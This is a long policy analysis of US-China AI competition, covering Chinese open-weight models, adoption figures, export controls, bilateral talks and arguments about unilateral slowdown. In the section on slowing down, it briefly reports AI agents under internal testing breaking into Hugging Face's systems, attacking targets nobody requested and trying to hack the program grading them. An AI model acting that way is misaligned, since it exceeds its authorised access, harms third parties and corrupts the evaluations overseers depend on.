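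Free weights also let a hospital or a bank run a model on its own machines, which keeps patient records or customer accounts in-house. The organization can train the model further on its own documents, and no supplier can raise the price or switch the model off. Running the largest models this way is expensive. At one byte each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's three trillion parameters alone would fill the memory of about 22 Nvidia H200 chips. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware. Most organizations therefore either choose a much smaller model or pay a hosting company, which may be American or European, to run a large one.

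Language support is another reason countries use Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, support 119 languages and dialects. Later that year AI Singapore, a government-backed program, built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen.

In June 2026 the US government gave foreign users a new reason to distrust American suppliers when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that the company called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide. Euronews called the episode a "wake-up call" for Europe in the headline of *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026), which reports that Anthropic believed the government had learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards.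 Newer versions of Fable were publicly available by December, but companies that had built products on Fable 5 had learned that a US government decision could shut those products down without warning.

This is a strong argument for open weights but a weaker one for China. A European company that relies on a Chinese lab's online service has the same problem, this time with the Chinese government. Since Amazon released Ergo, buyers have also had a strong American model whose weights they can keep.

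### How many people use them

No single figure shows how widely people use Chinese AI. The best-known estimates measure different things, and most predate the models of 2026.

Hugging Face is an American website where developers share AI models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of its downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. This was the first time China had led. But download counts don't show how much a model is used, because one copy may serve a million customers, another may sit unused, and automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. The count also leaves out closed models, which earn American companies most of their money.

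Derived models are better evidence that developers are building something. Stanford's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reported that 63% of new derived models uploaded to Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Many derived models are small experiments that nobody else uses, so the figure reflects what developers like to work with more than what the public uses.

Traffic data come closer to actual use. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, worked with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to study 100 trillion tokens. Chinese open models had 1.2% of weekly traffic in late 2024 and almost 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13% over the year. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and large companies usually buy directly from a supplier. Counting tokens also favors cheap models, because people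 use them for bulk work, so a model's share of traffic could be far larger than its share of revenue.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, is the main source on ordinary users. It estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Across Africa, DeepSeek use was two to four times as high as in other regions. The highest foreign shares are in countries where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services, so they partly reflect the absence of those competitors. A large share can also represent few people in a country where hardly anyone uses AI. The DeepSeek estimates don't count people who use Qwen, Kimi or an app that runs an unnamed Chinese model.

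Figures from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggest that 16% to 24% of American start-ups use Chinese models. He said in 2025 that a start-up using open models had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one, and later explained that only 20% to 30% of start-ups used open models at all. The claim that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models comes from misreading his first statement. Both figures are one investor's impression of the companies that seek funding.

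Governments are also competing for users. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus of both countries' efforts to build AI partnerships. Both can succeed in the same place because American chips can run Chinese models, so use of one doesn't show that the other is losing.

The figures suggest that by late 2025 China led in models that people download and modify, while the United States led by a wide margin in AI that people pay for. Chinese AI firms' much smaller revenues in 2026 are consistent with the American lead in paid AI.

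### Openness abroad and censorship at home

China's government promotes open AI abroad while controlling what its own citizens can read and write. Webster describes several layers of identity checks and surveillance on Chinese platforms, and says that models carry "some degree of political discipline" in their weights when companies release them. A user in Nairobi who downloads a Chinese model may therefore get some of Beijing's censorship with it. Users can retrain a model to remove this, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided. But retraining takes skill and money, and most people use a model as it comes.

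Chinese officials would add that every country regulates speech and that sovereignty means letting others do it their own way. That principle protects governments from one another, but not citizens whose own government wants to use AI for censorship. It also may not protect every community equally. For example, Taiwan is building a language model on its own data and in its own script to depend less on Chinese models, and Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that, despite its promises about cultural diversity.

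### Data and the bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's privacy policy says that it stores users' data in China, where a 2017 law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work. Several governments acted on concerns like these within months of R1's release:

- **Italy** ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, because the company had not properly explained what it collected or how it used it.
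- **Taiwan** barred government agencies from using DeepSeek, citing the risk that data would leak to China.
- **Australia** removed DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 on national security grounds.
- **South Korea** suspended new downloads the same month over privacy. Its regulator found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and the app returned in April after changes.
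- **Germany's** Berlin data protection authority asked Apple and Google in June 2025 to consider removing the app, because DeepSeek had not shown that data sent to China had the protection European law requires.

Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against DeepSeek under privacy law, which a company can satisfy by changing its practices. The Australian and Taiwanese bans stem from concerns about the Chinese state, so DeepSeek could do little to get them lifted.

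These concerns apply mainly to DeepSeek's own app and online service. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers does not have to send data to China. American services raise a similar problem, because a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. The problem is milder because American companies can challenge these demands in an independent court, and sometimes win.

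### Whether the free weights will last

China might support open release only while it is behind. Schaefer says Chinese companies may stop because training is getting more expensive, so they need more revenue, and because more capable models are more dangerous to give away. Some already keep their best models closed, such as the ByteDance model that topped the Chinese rankings in March 2026.

The Chinese government has also considered limiting foreign access to its AI. In July 2026, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On October 16, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal would ban some exports outright, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code.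 Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Other technologies, such as AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, would need an export license.

The draft is fairly lenient toward open models. It would exempt technology that is already public and give automatic licenses to companies that want to publish more. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft is stricter when a company installs a model containing restricted technology on a foreign customer's servers, which is what a customer worried about its data would want. Days later, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed their registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according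 to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, while the public could still comment on the draft.

Beijing had not cut off access by early November, but it was setting up a way to do so, because the ministry could stop granting the automatic licenses. Webster thinks it entirely possible that the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests will push Beijing toward tighter control, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because officials already have the Chinese internet under control.

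Users would keep any models they had downloaded, unlike Fable 5's customers, who lost access in June. But without newer versions, those models might be out of date for demanding work within a year.

The draft also weakens China's complaint about American controls. In July, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, but three months later his government cited national security to justify its own controls. The commerce ministry replies that the list is narrow and targets no country. American officials have similarly described the range of chips they restrict as narrow, though their rules do single out China.

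### Who sets the agenda

China proposed WAICO, hosts it in Shanghai and was the first to ratify it. Schaefer sees it as a way to push developing countries toward Chinese chips, models and standards. Schaefer also thinks the popularity of open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on them. Although Qwen is free, a health ministry that builds its software on it may find it expensive to switch to another model.

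The White House hopes its program to export American AI will have the same effect, so dependence is a reason for caution about both countries. A government can reduce its dependence by using open weights from more than one source and keeping engineers who can switch between them. It can also join WAICO and still buy from American companies, unless Washington or Beijing makes it choose. China's influence in WAICO will depend on who funds it, who staffs it and how members vote. If China supplies most of the money and experts, other members may have little influence even with equal formal rights.

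## The case that there is no single race to win

Some academics, former officials and technologists think the United States and China are not in a race that can be won, or at least not the one that policymakers in Washington describe. They make three arguments, any of which can be accepted without the other two: that AI has no finish line, that the two countries want different things from it, and that Americans largely invented the race to superintelligence and could bring it about by believing in it.

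### Why AI may have no finish line

AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning nearly every industry can use it. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, host James Lindsay compares AI to electricity and doubts that anybody won an electricity race. Countries gained from electricity by putting it to use, which took decades. By 1920, almost forty years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied only about half of the mechanical power in American factories. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, also argued in the January 2026 Foreign Affairs against the idea of a single AI race.

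In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson apply the point to weapons. A country with better military AI has an advantage until its rival copies it, and then the competition continues. They argue that a lasting win would require using the advantage to disable the rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They think officials who want that should say so instead of talking about a race.

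They also think knowledge spreads too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and kept quiet about how it worked. But competitors learned from the release that letting a model work longer on an answer improved the results, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic has also described distillation campaigns by three Chinese labs that involved over 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

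This argument is more convincing for ideas than for hardware. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper. Frontier AI needs those chips, and the United States still has a large lead in compute. Someone who accepts that ideas leak could also conclude that companies should stop the leaks, as Anthropic wants.

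The commercial argument is that customers can easily leave the leader for a cheaper or better model. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society and the guest on Lindsay's podcast, cites 2025 data from the coding tool Cursor, where the most popular model changed nearly every month. But programmers switch models more easily than almost anyone. Supporters of the American "stack" are counting on customers such as hospital systems, which find it much harder to change suppliers.

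AI also differs from electricity because a good enough AI model, unlike a generator, could help design a better version of itself. Each model would then help build the next one, a process called recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson consider whether this could produce a lasting lead, but they doubt it because returns on research usually diminish and because growth would run into limits on hardware and electricity, where China is strong.

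That reply depends on how fast AI progresses. If AI's ability doubled every three months in both countries, a country six months behind would stay six months behind, with a quarter of the leader's ability. If returns diminished instead, the same six months would matter less each year. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so the claim that there is no finish line is much easier to defend for AI as an industrial technology than for AI that can improve itself.

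### A contest can be real without a finish line

A supporter of American leadership can accept that the AI race has no finish line and still care who is ahead. Anthropic, for example, takes this view and wants the United States to be one or two years ahead. The competition between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War was similar. No number of ships would have ended it, but admirals in both countries had good reason to care who had more in a given year.

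Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead is worth having. They think it is worth about as much as a lead in any other major industry, so the government should weigh it against the harm that unregulated AI could do, as it does with drugs or cars. They are arguing against people who would accept almost any risk to stay ahead, such as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who has written that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend). The argument that the race has no finish line weakens Hegseth's position considerably, but it does much less to weaken the view that the United States should try to lead while it regulates.

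### Two countries with different aims

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that the competitors "are headed to different destinations." American companies are sprinting toward AGI and superintelligence, while China is putting "good enough" AI into factories, hospitals and schools. Graylin distinguishes four kinds of competition:

- a simple race to a benchmark, where someone wins but the lead soon changes hands;
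- an arms race, which runs on secrecy and on denying things to the other side;
- an innovation race, which has many rounds and many winners;
- a platform race, which depends on whose technology other people build on.

In Graylin's view, the United States is spending heavily on the benchmark and arms races, while China increasingly competes in innovation and platforms, which are worth more in the long run.

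There is plenty of evidence that China cares about putting AI to use. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has passed 100 million daily users, and China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman also treat the two countries as having different strategies and discuss why.

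China's reasons matter, because a country may pursue a modest goal by choice or because it lacks the means to pursue an ambitious one. Chinese labs can't buy the best chips, and they earn a small fraction of what American labs earn. A company in that position would concentrate on cheap, efficient models whatever it hoped to build eventually, and it might change course if it got the chips. Brookings, as noted earlier, attributes China's approach to both industry constraints and government priorities, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

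The contrast is also somewhat overstated. The White House has a program to spread American AI abroad, and American companies sell AI to offices, schools and hospitals. Several Chinese companies release models that compete directly with the best American ones.

Graylin has spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, and such companies lose sales when the US government restricts trade. This commercial interest is a reason to check the claims, just as it is a reason to check the claims of American lab executives who ask for chip controls. The claim about China's aims most needs checking.

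### A race that could make itself true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence came largely from American actors and could come true if enough people act on it.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by a co-author of Graylin's, traces the idea of controlling AI by controlling chips to researchers who worried about misuse by anyone, including terrorists. In 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China, and the first broad chip controls followed in October 2022. The essay also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen." He now argues that democracies must stay ahead.

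Arbel and Tokson explain how such a belief could become self-fulfilling. American officials think China is racing, so they speed up and cut off China's chips. Chinese officials see a rival that is arming and trying to hold them back, and respond by spending more. American officials then take the new spending as proof that they were right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look like threats to the other and both end up less safe.

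The history is less one-sided than this account suggests. In July 2017, more than five years before the American chip controls, China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese commentators also describe a race. Asia Times reported in 2026 that state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in "the global AI race." The idea of a race to superintelligence does seem to have been mostly American at first, but that doesn't make it false, because people with an interest in a claim are sometimes right.

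The feedback loop is hard to demonstrate too. American pressure clearly affected Chinese companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Graylin says that DeepSeek learned to train models cheaply because it couldn't buy the best chips, and that it hired so well because the United States had made it difficult for top Chinese students to come. But China's big chip programs began before the controls, so American policy probably sped up work already under way. Evidence that the prophecy was self-fulfilling would have to show that Beijing adopted the goal of reaching AGI first, and did so because of what Americans said or did.

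The critics don't entirely agree on whether there is a race to AGI. According to the Cairo Review essay, belief has already created an arms race. A year later Graylin, a collaborator of the essay's author, wrote that China wasn't running that race.

### Is China trying to reach AGI first?

Public plans suggest that the Chinese government isn't racing to build AGI. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 focuses on adoption and doesn't mention AGI. It sets a target of more than 70% use for smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Graylin describes a slower timetable, with 90% in nine or ten years. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is cautious about AGI and puts much more emphasis on using AI across the economy.

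The Chinese government also hasn't gathered the country's best chips into one project to train one enormous model. Its national computing network connects data centers so that many users can share them. Graylin describes the labs as fierce commercial rivals and says officials knew almost nothing about DeepSeek's work before January 2025. Regulators also review models before release, and by Graylin's count had checked 700 or 800 of them. A government that thought every week mattered would probably not require these reviews.

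The most telling evidence is Beijing's chip policy. When the United States agreed to sell Nvidia's H200, China made its own companies get approval before buying any. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China as it tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing seems to expect a long contest and to want to avoid depending on its rival. If it expected a few months' lead to decide the century, it would presumably buy every good chip it could get.

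Spending is weaker evidence, because Chinese companies have less money and fewer chips to spend it on, and we can't tell from their low spending what they would do with more of both. Graylin puts Chinese spending on AI at $50 billion to $80 billion a year and American spending at over $1 trillion, at least twelve times as much.

The first evidence on the other side is that the heads of several Chinese labs say they are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal, and the head of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has said the same of his company. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective, and that September he described it as a step toward superintelligence. Graylin says "one or two labs" in China think this way. That looks like an underestimate, because these three companies are among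 China's five or so leading developers and Alibaba is one of the country's biggest investors in AI.

Executives everywhere have reason to talk like this, because grand goals attract researchers and investors. But Chinese labs have also produced models to match their ambitions. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American one. Graylin mentions a Chinese food delivery company that trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips. These results show that China could compete for AGI, but not that its government has decided to.

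Some of the Chinese state's actions are ambiguous. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. The fund covers the AI industry in general, and the four biggest American spenders plan to spend more than that every five days in 2026. Press reports in early 2025 said the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. A government racing to AGI might do that, but so might one worried about trade secrets, foreign recruiters or arrests.

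A Chinese government plan is good evidence of what Beijing wants its officials to do, because ministries and provinces take their targets from it, but a public plan wouldn't mention a secret program. The White House's plan doesn't define winning as reaching AGI either, but as having the largest AI ecosystem. In both countries, the people who say most openly that they are building AGI work for companies.

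A secret program would still be hard to hide completely. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. If Beijing began a crash program, leading Chinese researchers would probably stop publishing too, and commercial labs would run short of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China has AI chips equal to about two million of Nvidia's H100s. A project that took a quarter of them would use the equivalent of half a million H100s, leaving fewer chips for companies like Alibaba and Moonshot.

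Public evidence of this kind was missing in November 2026. Chinese labs usually publish detailed papers with their major releases, and Moonshot had just given away the weights of its best model. The export rules that Beijing proposed in October are a small step toward secrecy, though they would let companies keep releasing models openly. A central directive that named AGI as a goal with a deadline would be better proof of a state sprint, as would a single site that took a large share of the country's chips. For now, the evidence fits a country whose leading companies want AGI and whose government cares more about adoption and making its own chips.

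The Chinese government's attitude to open release could change faster than a five-year plan. Graylin recounts that officials first rebuked Liang for giving away such a good model, then dropped the objection when the world reacted well. By July 2026 they were discussing whether to limit foreign access to China's best models, the second shift in about 18 months. Because intentions can change this quickly, military planners prefer to ask what a rival could do rather than what it wants.

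China's ability to act on a new goal would change more slowly, since it has little more than a tenth of the world's AI compute and can't quickly get more. But its two million chips are probably more than enough for a very large training run. Many of them are scattered across sites or busy serving customers, so Beijing would need time to bring them together. The United States would likely get some warning, but perhaps less than the overall ratio of compute suggests.

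### What the critics would do instead

Arbel and Tokson want the United States to lead by making AI more useful, reliable and safe. They would base regulation on cost-benefit analysis, invest in chips, data centers and power generation, and pursue safety standards and agreements on military AI with other countries. Hardly any of this depends on China's goals, since the United States would still want more electricity and reliable models even if China turned out to be racing to build AGI.

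Graylin's proposals depend on it more. One is to narrow export controls to real military threats and to dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons. Another is to treat AI like the Space Race, by which Graylin means the civilian technology that came out of it, though the comparison fits poorly with the claim that AI has no finish line. The third is to open channels between the two governments on AI safety, because both want to avoid runaway AI and keep dangerous tools away from terrorists. The Cairo Review essay similarly argues that no global safety rules can work without China.

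The case for talks between the two governments is a good deal stronger than the case for selling China more chips. If the critics are wrong about China, Washington will have lost very little by talking, but it can't get back any chips sold after it relaxed its controls. Graylin partly concedes this by accepting that some controls might gain time in a war, and that officials may have seen intelligence that the public hasn't.

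### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to begin official talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first round took place in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

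Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later, and each government published its own list of results. The White House's wording appears in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and China's in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
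| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." China's list leaves this out and uses "AI" throughout. Since the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, the two texts seem to cover the same subject.

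Neither passage limits what either country may build or provides for inspections. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House text doesn't define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Washington would have to decide whether that was serious enough to report.

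Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced the start of a new dialogue. This may be the round promised in both texts, though Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and not a strong source.

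Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. In that account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump suggested that they cooperate on "super intelligence." The main evidence for the military understanding is therefore one American official's description. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

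Bessent's description of the understanding is ambiguous. He first referred to "any" military decision, but then said AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions." Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. A rule about any decision would forbid this, while a rule about major actions might allow it as long as a person had ordered the overall attack. If the United States and China both meant it, the understanding would go further than their earlier agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is a political statement, not a treaty.

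Arbel and Tokson wrote in May that cooperation on safety is inconceivable as long as the only question is who finishes first. The autumn's agreements count somewhat against this. Bessent defended the military understanding while insisting that American labs must stay ahead, and the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules that same week. Governments can evidently race and still talk about accidents. But nothing they have agreed to so far would slow either country down, so it is unknown whether they would accept a limit that would.

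Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, with their dispute over AI chips still unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

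## Should a leading country slow down on its own?

The United States could slow down without waiting for China to agree. That would be *unilateral restraint*, in which one country slows or gives up frontier development without a promise from its rivals to do the same. People use the idea to mean at least four different policies:

- **Stopping:** developers train nothing more capable than today's models.
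- **Slowing:** developers keep training, but limit how fast their models improve so that safety work can keep up.
- **Delaying release:** developers keep improving their models but don't let the public use the newest ones yet.
- **Spending part of a lead:** developers go as fast as they can until a model worries them, then give up some months to make it safe.

Critics often argue against a different policy from the one being proposed. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a mock dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a treaty with China and the other keeps replying that China will win if America pauses alone. It quotes the campaign group PauseAI and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both want a pause that includes other major powers, and says that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral one. That is mostly true of stopping, although a few campaigners think a country should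 pause whatever its rivals do. The other three policies have many more supporters, and any of them that delays development by months also increases the risk that a rival will win, though by less than stopping would.

Delaying a model's release doesn't slow development, though it is the measure most easily mistaken for doing so. The Chinese publication 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the latest scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. Holding a model back keeps criminals from misusing it, but doesn't protect anyone from harm the model causes while the company uses it internally. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

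### Reasons to slow down alone

An American company's model can harm Americans whether or not China has one like it. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The most capable models are American, so an American slowdown would delay the most immediate version of this danger. But if a Chinese lab reached the same level six months later with no better safeguards, the danger would still arrive, so a slowdown is worth little unless it produces better safeguards.

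Amodei thinks slowing down could now help make AI safer. He saw little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. AI also helps with the research. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* once thought slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers.

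Other countries could also use the results of safety research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so whoever learns to control one has good reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This argument supports safety research, which reduces a country's lead only if it takes people and computing time away from making models more capable.

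A slowdown could also make an agreement easier to reach. Chinese officials who fear that America is about to gain a permanent advantage have reason to hurry, and they would have less reason if they could see America slowing down. A government is also more believable when it asks others to accept a limit it already observes. Both effects depend on Beijing being able to check what American companies are doing in private.

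### Reasons to keep going

The strongest reason against slowing down now is that it could make stopping later harder. A lead lets a country pause without falling behind, as Aschenbrenner argues, so a country that slows down while its models are still manageable may have no lead left when one becomes dangerous. Someone who is very worried about losing control of AI can therefore oppose an early slowdown and want to keep the lead for a more dangerous moment. But it won't be obvious when that moment has come, and a government that always expects a more dangerous one may never pause.

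A less careful developer might also get to the most powerful AI first. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that many Chinese labs lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability. But Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company. The evidence doesn't show that Chinese labs would be more reckless than American labs that felt rushed.

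Critics also warn that researchers and investors would leave a country that slowed down. A few months of slower progress probably wouldn't drive many away, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and a data center can't move. A limit lasting years would be a bigger problem, because companies could build their next data centers in a country that had no limit.

Finally, a rival might see restraint as weakness or as a trick. Some Chinese commentators, such as the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, already see it as a trick.

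### What a six-month pause would do to a six-month lead

Much of the disagreement comes down to how the follower reacts. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and stops for *P* months, and that a share *d* of the follower's progress depends on the leader continuing to make progress. During the pause, the follower advances by *P* × (1 − *d*) months' worth of its normal progress. The lead afterwards is:

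*L* − *P* × (1 − *d*)

The first column of figures below shows the results if the leader is six months ahead and pauses for six months. The other two show the results if it instead works at half speed for six months, or works at full speed but releases nothing.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader | Lead after a full stop | Lead after working at half speed | Lead after releasing nothing |
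|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Half | 3 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Nearly all (90%) | 5.4 months | 5.7 months | 11.4 months |

A full stop uses up the leader's whole lead if the follower is independent, but less than three weeks of it if the follower depends almost entirely on the leader. If the lead were only three months to begin with, about the lowest current estimate, the same stop would put an independent follower three months ahead and let a half-dependent one catch up.

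The last column assumes that the follower learns only from released models, not from leaks or researchers who change jobs. If so, holding models back would widen the lead, because American labs would keep learning from their own newest models while Chinese labs could not. But it would not slow the development of dangerous models.

The formula also assumes that a dependent follower slows down as soon as the leader stops. But a follower that mainly copies would still have six months of the leader's existing work to catch up on, so it would probably keep going at close to its usual speed, draw level after about six months and then stall. A six-month pause would therefore use up nearly all of the lead even if the follower were very dependent. After a year's pause, an independent follower would be six months ahead, while a pure copier would still be level.

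### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

The online essay *America First* points out that two popular claims are hard to reconcile, that Chinese labs keep up by copying American models and that China would race ahead if America slowed down. If the first is true, American companies could slow progress worldwide without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, but some evidence bears on it.

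Distillation clearly works. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek described training a medium-sized model in two ways. The model solved 47% of the questions on a hard high school mathematics contest after practicing on problems by itself, and 72.6% after learning from about 800,000 examples prepared largely with the stronger R1. This shows how much a weaker model can gain from a better one, though it isn't evidence that DeepSeek copied an American model, since R1 is DeepSeek's own. Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs of making 16 million exchanges with its models, about twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used. DeepSeek also wrote that going beyond the current frontier would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), which is consistent with the view that a lab can catch up by copying but then stalls.

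Published research helped followers more when American labs explained most of what they did. Those labs are now much more secretive. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

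Chinese labs also depend on American-designed chips, but an American pause in training wouldn't take any away from them. A pause might make more available, if American companies bought fewer and the government allowed Nvidia to sell the rest abroad. Export controls slow China whether or not American labs slow down, so a pause with tight controls would shrink the American lead much less than a pause without them.

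Chinese labs also do original research. In 2024, DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text, and a form of post-training that takes less compute, which it later used for R1. *America First* credits Chinese labs with several techniques that American labs now use, so American labs also depend on Chinese research to some extent.

The best Chinese open models have stayed roughly three or four months behind since early 2025, with about a seventh of America's compute. Their developers probably could not have done this without either learning a lot from American work or being very good at research themselves. The top and bottom rows of the table are therefore both unlikely, but nobody has measured where the truth lies between them. *America First* suggests estimating how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from public American models.

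Policy could also change the answer. Anthropic wants a crackdown on distillation. If it worked, Chinese labs would slow down at first, but they would also learn to manage without American models, so a later American pause would do less to hold them back.

### The 2026 slowdown debate

Most people who called for a slowdown in 2026 made it conditional on others joining. But on May 21, hours before the signing ceremony, Trump called off an executive order to rein in AI because he feared it would weaken America's position. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

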